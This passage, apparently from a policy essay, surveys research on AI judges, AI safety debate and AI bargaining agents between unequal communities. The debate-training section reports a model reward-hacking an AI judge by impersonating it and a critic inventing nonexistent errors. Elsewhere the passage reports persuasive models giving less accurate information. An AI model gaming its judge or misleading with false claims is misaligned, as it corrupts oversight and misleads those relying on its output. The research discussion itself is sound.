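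Emotional appeals have also had mixed results with newer models. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a personal statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. For 15 of the 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 8% of cases and harsher in 14%. An advocate that relied on emotion could therefore harm its own side. However, these jurors had no opposing speech to compare with the statement, and some verdicts might have changed even if Wu had asked the same question twice.

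In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recreated real Chinese civil trials with AI models as the judge, plaintiff and defendant, and strengthened one side at a time. Another model scored how closely each simulated judgment matched the real one. The average score was 5.47 with ordinary parties, 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and 4.91 with a stronger defendant.

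Chen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff who argues more clearly helps the judge understand who is claiming what. If so, better advocacy can improve a decision when it comes from the right side. But if plaintiffs won most of the real cases, anything that helped plaintiffs would have raised the score. The comparison is also weak evidence about how much advocacy matters, because it used only 30 cases and the same model as judge and grader.

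### Who chooses the judge

The choice of AI judge can matter as much as the choice of advocate. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, describes a comparison based on 99 real complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Human jurors recruited online had already decided these complaints through Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform. The researchers gave two AI models the same files and rules as the jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, with Claude's total closer to the human results.

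They then repeated the exercise with the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It reached a different result in 11 cases, and ten of those changes favoured the company. The company's win rate rose from 86% to 95% with no change in the evidence or the arguments.

Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly than Opus 4.7. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and the company produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found the company's defence weak but ruled that the customer had still not proved the claim.

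Among the disclosure models, Opus 4.7 drew a conclusion from the company's silence, but Opus 4.8 did not. This difference would matter a great deal to Lowmoor, whose evidence is a notebook, while its opponent holds the readings. An update that made the adjudicator stricter about proof would favour communities with instruments, even if the adjudicator treated every advocate alike. The communities would need to agree on who may choose or update the model, because Port Sabine could benefit more from a favourable version than from a better advocate.

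People who founded, work for or supervise Kleros wrote the post, so they have a commercial interest in how people settle disputes online. They propose a panel of several models, whose leanings might average out. That works only if the models make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the votes in AI juries were not independent, so adding jurors improved accuracy less than a calculation assuming independence would predict. If all the models rated the same style of argument highly, the panel would still favour the advocate who wrote in it.

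### Where AI systems already help to decide

These questions have begun to matter outside experiments, now that the American Arbitration Association has launched an AI arbitrator. Mealey's (2026) discussed it with practitioners as a tool for construction disputes. In *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), the association's chief technology officer says the idea is "to let the AI lead" while a person reviews and validates the output. In *AAA's AI Arbitrator*, Doria (2025) called the arbitrator a cautious first step compared with a proposal for AI to decide cases alone, subject to appeal to a human judge.

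Courts mostly use AI to assist human judges. Suttle reports that IBM is working with regional courts in Germany on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments. The British government plans to give judges in the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes in England and Wales, AI assistants for research and case analysis. Researchers at Northwestern University found that about 60% of US judges use AI tools in their work. But a court in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI.

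A human reviewer doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of a better advocate. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle points out that a model used for research and analysis still shapes a person's decision, especially when that person is short of time. A reviewer who reads only the AI's draft may never see the weaker side's best point if the draft leaves it out.

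## AI debate when the debaters are unequal

AI safety researchers have studied a contest like the one in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, but on questions with known answers, so they can count the judge's mistakes. In what they call a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right.

### Why lying should be harder than exposing a lie

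Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their premise is that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

A false answer needs false claims to support it. The opponent can challenge one of those claims, the liar has to defend it with further claims, and the opponent can then challenge one of these. After enough rounds, the dispute is about a single claim that the adjudicator can check. Suppose Port Sabine denies that its relay caused the speech and cites a log with 1,000 entries. If each round halves the part of the log in dispute, ten rounds narrow the debate to one entry, which the adjudicator can check without reading the others.

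*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope behind AI debate, which is that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own). This applies to two equally capable debaters who both play as well as possible. The honest debater has to notice which claim is false and keep the debate on it. Lowmoor's cheap advocate missed that the two logs were an hour apart, so it would never have steered the debate towards the clocks.

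In theory, debaters do not always need equal resources. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. If every dispute were like that, Lowmoor would need only enough computing power to set out its own case in checkable steps, and any computing power Port Sabine had beyond that would not help it.

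### Arguments too tangled to fault

A debater can sometimes know that a conclusion is false without being able to say which step of the argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that an opponent can only guess where the flaw in such an argument is, and so has nothing definite to show the judge.

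Suppose Port Sabine submits a 100-step calculation that concludes the hills block its signal, and one step is wrong. Lowmoor's advocate knows the conclusion is false because Lowmoor's handsets went quiet when the relay was off, but it may challenge only one step and has a 1% chance of finding the error. Lending Lowmoor an advocate as good as Port Sabine's would not help much, because that advocate would also be guessing. Even Port Sabine's advocate may not know where the error is.

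Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim.

The estimator therefore never has to name the faulty step. If Lowmoor's advocate gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If Port Sabine doesn't know which step is false either, it can't easily show that any one of these estimates is badly wrong.

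But the same tactic would work against an honest calculation. If all 100 steps were true, a dishonest estimator could still say 99% for each and make the conclusion look doubtful, though no estimate was off by more than one percentage point. The proof therefore assumes that the truth has a stable argument for it, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument from several independent bearings on the signal might be stable in this sense, but a long chain of steps that must all be true is not. The guarantee that the honest side wins also holds only if that side can use about as much computation as its opponent, so the proof offers little to a community that can't.

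*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that in prover-estimator debate, any dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. Lowmoor's advocate would have to work out Port Sabine's strategy before answering. The paper's own protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas earlier guarantees allowed dishonesty on a small fraction of questions. A weaker advocate would find it easier to follow an honest strategy that does not depend on the opponent's, although it would still have to carry out each step correctly.

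### What being right is worth

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of how much skill matters between real debaters, which theorems about ideal play don't show. The models it used are now far out of date.

The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued over two possible answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Each debate had three rounds with a strict word limit. When two copies of the same strong debater argued, AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

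Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths, built from four models. To make some of them stronger, they had the debater write up to 32 versions of each argument and let another model pick the most persuasive. Each debater faced four of the others, and each matched pair argued both sides of 291 questions. From the results, Khan and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which

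chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. Each debater then received two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were generally better at defending the right answer, and the gap between their two ratings was larger for more persuasive debaters.

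Suppose that being right is worth 100 points. The table shows what happens if one side's advocate is also more skilled.

| Skill lead of the stronger advocate | Weaker side wins when it is right | Stronger side wins when it is right | Judge accuracy if each side is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 points | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| 200 points | 36% | 85% | 60% |
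| 300 points | 24% | 91% | 57% |

If the side that is right faces an opponent with 100 more points of skill, each side has an even chance of winning. If the opponent has 200 more, the right side's chance falls to 36%. The judge's accuracy falls by only four percentage points over the same range, because the judge makes more mistakes against the weaker side but fewer against the stronger one. Someone who monitored only accuracy would see a small decline and miss a gap of 49 percentage points in the chance of winning between equally good cases.

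We can estimate the real values from the published win rates. The 76% accuracy between equal debaters corresponds to an advantage of about 200 rating points for being right, and the gaps in skill were sometimes larger. In the table below, the rating gap is calculated from each match's win rate. The last column gives an upper limit, which assumes that the weaker debater was right every time it won.

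| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Rating gap | Most the weaker debater can have won when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 54% | 24 | 93% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one attempt | Claude 2.1, one attempt | 58% | 58 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one attempt | 77% | 214 | 45% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 82% | 262 | 36% |
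| Claude 2.1, revised after criticism | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one attempt | 86.5% | 323 | 27% |

In the last match, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 13.5% of its debates. It defended the right answer in half of them, so it won at most 27% of those, and the judge was correct in at most 63.5% of all debates. A large enough difference in skill therefore led the judge to choose the wrong answer in most debates where the weaker model was right, even though verified quotations and unambiguous answers favoured the truth.

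The third match had the same model on both sides, so the difference came entirely from writing more drafts and choosing among them. A community could gain that advantage by paying for more computation. The returns diminished for a stronger model. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts beat the same model choosing from four only 53% of the time, and 32 drafts were no better than 16.

Khan and colleagues also read the debates that human judges got wrong. The most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. Weaker AI debaters also tended to invent quotations. A judge would be right to distrust an invented quotation, but a party with a good case would still lose because of its advocate's mistake.

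When a single AI adviser argued unopposed for an answer that might be right or wrong, AI judges were correct only 54% of the time, and their accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. In debates between copies of the same model, accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues' main result, that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers, thus depends on both sides improving together.

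Kenton and colleagues later confirmed this only partly, using five debaters and nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Every debater was again better at defending the right answer than the wrong one, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. The choice of debater made less difference to the verdict on questions where the judge had all the debaters' information. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters when the judges can't look things up. If so, giving the adjudicator direct access to Port Sabine's readings would reduce the value of a better advocate.

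They also noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculated that models prefer text from their own family. If so, a community might gain by hiring an advocate from the same model family as the adjudicator.

### When the critic is wrong

An adjudicator may be weaker than one or both of the advocates. Elasky and colleagues tested how much a weaker judge benefits from hearing an objection. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that counts both accepting incorrect solutions and rejecting correct ones as errors. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

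The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up performing within three points of the critic. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judges mostly summarised the critic's objection. One of them, a small open model from OpenAI, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. This is consistent with an older suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

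A judge that follows the critic will also be wrong when the critic is wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post about the same project, reports how often judges labelled solutions correctly when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
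| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Part of the drop comes from question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions and judges would too. Also, nobody had asked the critic to mislead, and it was free to agree with the proposer, so this was not a contest between opposed advocates. Still, the critic helped overall in the second pairing, so a judge can benefit from an able critic on average and yet be wrong more than half the time when the critic is mistaken.

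Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. A second adviser on the proposer's side was not a substitute for the critic. Lowmoor may therefore gain more from one competent, independent examination of Port Sabine's case than from the resources to match its length.

### Human judges, AI judges and panels

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI models as judges of the same kind of debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

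The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. When participants each read one debate on the question and then answered it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Accuracy started low in the debate condition partly because the study balanced people with a true general belief about the topic against people with a false one.

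| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B were clearly larger than chance would explain. The larger AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, and they still finished well ahead of the people. The results therefore don't favour human adjudicators over AI ones. They also show that hearing both sides can make a weak AI judge worse, since a debate between two equally skilled debaters caused Gemma, a small model, to lose 24 points.

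Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, the largest correction among the bigger models. These judges may have been following the instruction more than holding a belief, but an honest advocate might find it just as hard to correct an adjudicator that is mistaken about how radio signals travel.

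Carro and colleagues found that human judges did better when their answers were combined. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, it rose from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Panels of AI judges gained much less. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The copies tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three without a consensus rule, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time.

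This reversed in panels that mixed different models. In mixed panels of seven, judges in a correct minority gave in 11% of the time and those in a mistaken minority 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different invented backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the models or the backgrounds caused the reversal.

The case for mixed panels is stronger when one advocate is much better than the other. An argument that exploits a weakness in one model will probably work on every copy of that model. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, whose work Carro and colleagues discuss, argue on theoretical grounds that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

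### Training debaters to win

The debaters so far were general-purpose models that someone had asked to argue. Rich communities would probably train advocates to win before the adjudicator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in this way on mathematics problems, rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

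Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy soon fell while its rewards rose. When the same model played both solver and critic, with the critic earning whatever reward the solver did not, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when rewards came from an answer key.

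Kenton and colleagues then told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver eventually became about as accurate as one that had not received it. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake, which supports Irving, Christiano and Amodei's premise.

A misleading critic was more of a problem. In a test with a deliberately weakened judge, researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The solver's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge believed these claims often enough that its verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate. Worse verdicts may be tolerable when the goal is to train an accurate solver, but the goal in a dispute between communities is the verdict itself.

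In early runs without a word limit, the critic also wrote longer and longer messages until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models and methods, debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge during training unless someone restricts what they can do.

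In another test, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic an answer key during training. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. An advocate for Lowmoor could likewise know exactly what was wrong with Port Sabine's case and still fail to persuade the adjudicator.

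The solver and the critic were always the same model, so none of these runs tested a well-trained advocate against a poorly trained one. For understanding communities with unequal means, the obvious next experiment is to train one side ten times as long as the other and measure how often the judge still finds the right answer.

### From facts to values

Debate research is most useful for disputes like the one over where the speech came from. Even there, most results come from copies of one model arguing with each other, and the questions were about stories, code, science and mathematics. In a dispute over what "interfere" means, neither reading is simply correct, so neither advocate has the advantage of being right. With nothing to offset the difference in skill, an advocate with a 200-point lead would win 76% of the time with either reading. On the same scale, the stronger advocate's win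 rates of 58% to 70% in Suttle and Lillis's hard legal cases correspond to leads of about 56 to 147 points.

Parts of an interpretive dispute can still have checkable answers. If Port Sabine says that three earlier rulings treated spill as harmless, Lowmoor can challenge the claim and the adjudicator can read the rulings. Debate could expose a false claim about a precedent just as it could expose a false entry in a log. Debate would not settle how much weight to give a community's wish to be left alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, an AI judge may find it substantially harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

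Carro and colleagues' earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective and moral questions, so it could not measure judge accuracy. It found that models argue better for positions they already favour. Two communities could therefore spend the same amount on identical advocates and still be unequally represented. If the model's leanings are closer to those of Port Sabine, a trading city, than to those of Lowmoor, whose farmers refuse broadcasts, it will argue Port Sabine's side better.

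## Bargaining and persuasion by unequal AI systems

Many disputes between communities would never reach a ruling. At the Israeli High Court, most successful petitioners got what they wanted through a settlement. The adjudicator doesn't weigh the arguments in a settlement, so a weak advocate could get its community a much worse deal even if every ruling were fair. Several recent experiments have had AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf) bargain with stronger or weaker ones.

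### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals, and the employees could not step in.

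Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after answering a survey about all four.

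| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, which could be chance |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, which could be chance |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner about a fifth of the median price, or an eighth of the mean, on each deal. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did.

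The agents chose their own trading partners, so the price differences may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better. That would still be an advantage of having Opus. The employees were colleagues trading for small sums in a friendly market, and the gap could be quite different between communities with a lot at stake.

### A disadvantage that people did not notice

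The employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the employees' rankings of their results also showed no clear preference for either model. Of the employees surveyed, 28 had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. A sample this small could miss a modest preference for Opus, but it would probably have shown a strong one.

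A deal shows little about what a better agent would have achieved. The seller who got $38 for a broken bicycle had no reason to expect the $65 that a better agent got. Anthropic could see the difference only because it ran the same market several times with different models.

Suppose Lowmoor's advocate settles the signals dispute by accepting an offer to turn down the relay from midnight until four. Lowmoor may be pleased and never learn that Port Sabine would have agreed to dusk until dawn. In a hearing, Lowmoor would at least know that it had lost, but it might not know why. If its advocate failed to notice that the two logs were an hour apart, the adjudicator would find that the logs did not match, and nobody in Lowmoor would have a reason to doubt it.

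A community with a weaker advocate may therefore have grounds to complain without knowing it, so an adjudicator that waited for complaints about unequal advocacy might receive very few. When asked whether their hearing was fair, as in Thibaut and Walker's studies, the parties could also give high ratings to a procedure that consistently favours the richer side.

### When the weaker agent is buying or selling

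A gap in ability can hurt one side more than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. The buyer's agent had a budget, only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree on a price.

Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weak agent costs its owner, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that had ended in a deal for every pairing.

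| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% |
| Weak | Strong | 3% to 5% |
| Strong | Weak | 11% to 17% |

Compared with deals between two strong agents, a weak buyer paid 1% to 2% more and a weak seller received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was over $1 million, so these percentages depend mostly on the most expensive items. The models are far out of date, but the difference between buyers and sellers is still a reason to check whether a weak advocate does more harm to a community that brings a complaint or to one that answers it.

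Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. The smaller Qwen model went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents were told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but they revealed it when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. An advocate that made the same mistake for Lowmoor would tell Port Sabine the least Lowmoor would accept.

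Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of agents with tight budgets.

### Better models or better instructions

Two communities with the same model could still get unequal results if one gives it better instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with negotiations over a used Toyota. Participants wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned more if their agents did well.

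The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes were, if anything, more spread out when agents running the same model bargained for people than when people bargained for themselves. More detailed figures come from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in the finding that instructions matter. It reports that 299 participants used agents and 304 did not, and that about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money depended on who had written the instructions. People bargaining for themselves split the money equally in about 35% of deals, while agents did so in about 14%. If communities usually settle small quarrels by splitting the difference, using AI advocates could remove a custom that protects the weaker side.

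Participants' measured traits, such as personality and gender, explained only about 17% of the variation. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency". Lowmoor has declined all outside broadcasts and may have little experience with AI, so it would probably have less machine fluency than Port Sabine, even if it were lent Port Sabine's model.

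Anthropic's experiment seems to show the opposite. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better than the rest once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, while the choice of model made a clear difference. Imas says in his slides that better models made "not much of a difference". Differences in design may explain much of the conflict. Anthropic based each agent's instructions on a short interview with Claude, which would have evened out differences in how well people write instructions, and it tested only whether an aggressive style helped. Imas and colleagues had people write their own full strategies.

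*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats the person, the instructions and the company that supplies the model as separate sources of unequal results. For instructions, it cites the competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), where participants repeatedly refined their agents' instructions over about 120,000 negotiations.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. The agents' rankings of pairs of books matched those of the employees they represented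 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, a skilled advocate that misunderstood what Lowmoor wanted could negotiate a large payment when the community only wanted quiet nights.

### Bargaining with a ruling in the background

In these experiments, a party that disliked the offer could walk away and be no worse off. Port Sabine can't walk away from Lowmoor's complaint, because the adjudicator will decide it if the two sides fail to agree. Each side will therefore compare any offer with what it expects from a hearing.

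Suppose a favourable ruling is worth $100,000 to Lowmoor and a hearing costs nothing. With an even chance of winning, Lowmoor should refuse any settlement worth less than $50,000. If Port Sabine's better advocate would win 58% of hearings, as the stronger advocate did before the least persuadable AI judges, Lowmoor's chance falls to 42% and it should accept anything above $42,000. The lowest settlement it should accept has therefore fallen by $8,000 before negotiations begin, and it may lose more if its advocate is also the less skilled negotiator. Making the adjudicator harder to sway would improve Lowmoor's settlements as well as its rulings, but it would not make Lowmoor's advocate better at bargaining.

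### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents and differences in their quality and number. Their framework covers both a community with a low-quality agent and a community with none.

Availability means that a community can use an agent at all. There must be an agent that the community is allowed to use, can afford, has the infrastructure to run, and knows how to operate. Lowmoor would fail this test if the adjudicator accepted evidence only through an AI agent and nobody in Lowmoor knew how to set one up. Access to a good model is not enough, because a working agent also needs software around the model and connections to other systems.

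An agent's quality includes its reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning ability and tools to matter most for inequality. Suppose both communities use the same model, but only Port Sabine's advocate can query a database of ship movements and run software that predicts how signals travel over hills. Lowmoor's advocate could reason just as well about the relay but couldn't test Port Sabine's calculation.

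Quantity is the number of agents a community can run at once. Port Sabine might set 500 agents to search every past ruling for a helpful precedent, while Lowmoor can pay for only one. More copies don't always help, because similar agents tend to produce overlapping work. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several weaker agents outperformed a single stronger one, particularly when they used different models or tools. A poor community might therefore do better with a few cheap, varied agents than with one expensive one.

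Agents could also narrow the gaps between communities. Sharp and colleagues point out that agents can fill in forms, pursue benefits that people didn't know they could claim, and perform tasks that used to require costly experts. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, suggest that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants and brokers.

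Pattison and colleagues also expect users' agents to identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints, which could weaken one of the main advantages of a repeat player. If ten communities' agents found that they all had complaints about Port Sabine's relays, they could refuse separate settlements and agree to bring the case about emergency calls first. Port Sabine could then no longer ensure that the adjudicator heard only the complaint about a faint hum.

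Unequal AI advocacy between communities is so far more a possibility than a finding. Some studies show that AI helps less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues note that these workers used AI as a tool, and the benefit might not carry over to agents that do the whole job. They expect most people to have access to basic agents, but inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. Communities with few alternatives would also depend more on their agents, so a faulty agent or a service outage would hurt them more. Publicly provided agents might reduce these problems.

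### Persuading people

Even with an AI adjudicator, people would review draft rulings and decide whether to accept settlements and whether their community should remain under the shared rules. A community with a more persuasive AI system could try to influence these people directly.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined what makes conversational AI persuasive, using 17 models and 707 political issues. Differences in post-training (further training after a model has learned from general text) had the largest effect among the most advanced models. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 percentage points in how far they moved people's views, while the estimated gain from a model ten times larger than the current frontier was about 1.6 points.

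Much of the effect came from the amount of information in the messages. When a larger model, different training or different instructions led a system to put more information in its messages, it also became more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual made less difference. Port Sabine might therefore gain more from giving its system plenty of facts to cite than from studying the people who review rulings.

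The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate information. Post-training that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate, though sometimes by only about two percentage points. A person in conversation can rarely check dozens of claims, but an adjudicator could check each one against the record. If part of a strong advocate's success comes from false claims, checking them would reduce its advantage without penalising it for arguing well.

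AI systems can also be more persuasive than people who are paid to persuade. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned more if they steered quiz-takers towards particular answers. The quiz-takers followed the model more often than they followed the people, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model raised their scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

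In that experiment, no second persuader argued for the other answer. Unopposed advisers similarly misled Khan and colleagues' AI judges, and people who hear only from Port Sabine's system would face the same risk. Results from human audiences are also a poor guide to how much an advocate would sway an AI adjudicator, since Suttle and Lillis found large differences even between AI judges.

### Whether extra strength stops helping

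If the benefit of a stronger model eventually levels off, poor communities could catch up by waiting for good models to become cheap. The persuasion estimates provide some support for this. The benefit keeps growing with model size, but further gains soon become very expensive, because each gain of about 1.6 points requires a model ten times larger. At that rate, a model would have to be about 160 times larger to gain the 3.5 points that separated the two versions of GPT-4o.

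Bargaining results are less clear. Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen models, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, and found that larger models generally got better deals. But even the largest was small by current standards, so the trend may not continue among the strongest models. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both recent models at the time, the gap between them still affected prices. Sharp and colleagues think that where gains from better models taper off, a cheaper agent could be good enough for most basic uses, even if the best models keep an advantage.

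Being good enough is less useful in a dispute than in bargaining, because a slightly worse bargainer usually gets a slightly worse price, but a ruling may give everything to one side. An extra 1.6 points of persuasion would change the verdict if the adjudicator were 49% confident in Port Sabine's case, but not if it were 20% confident. A small remaining gap between advocates would therefore matter mostly in close cases, which are also the cases that parties are least likely to settle.

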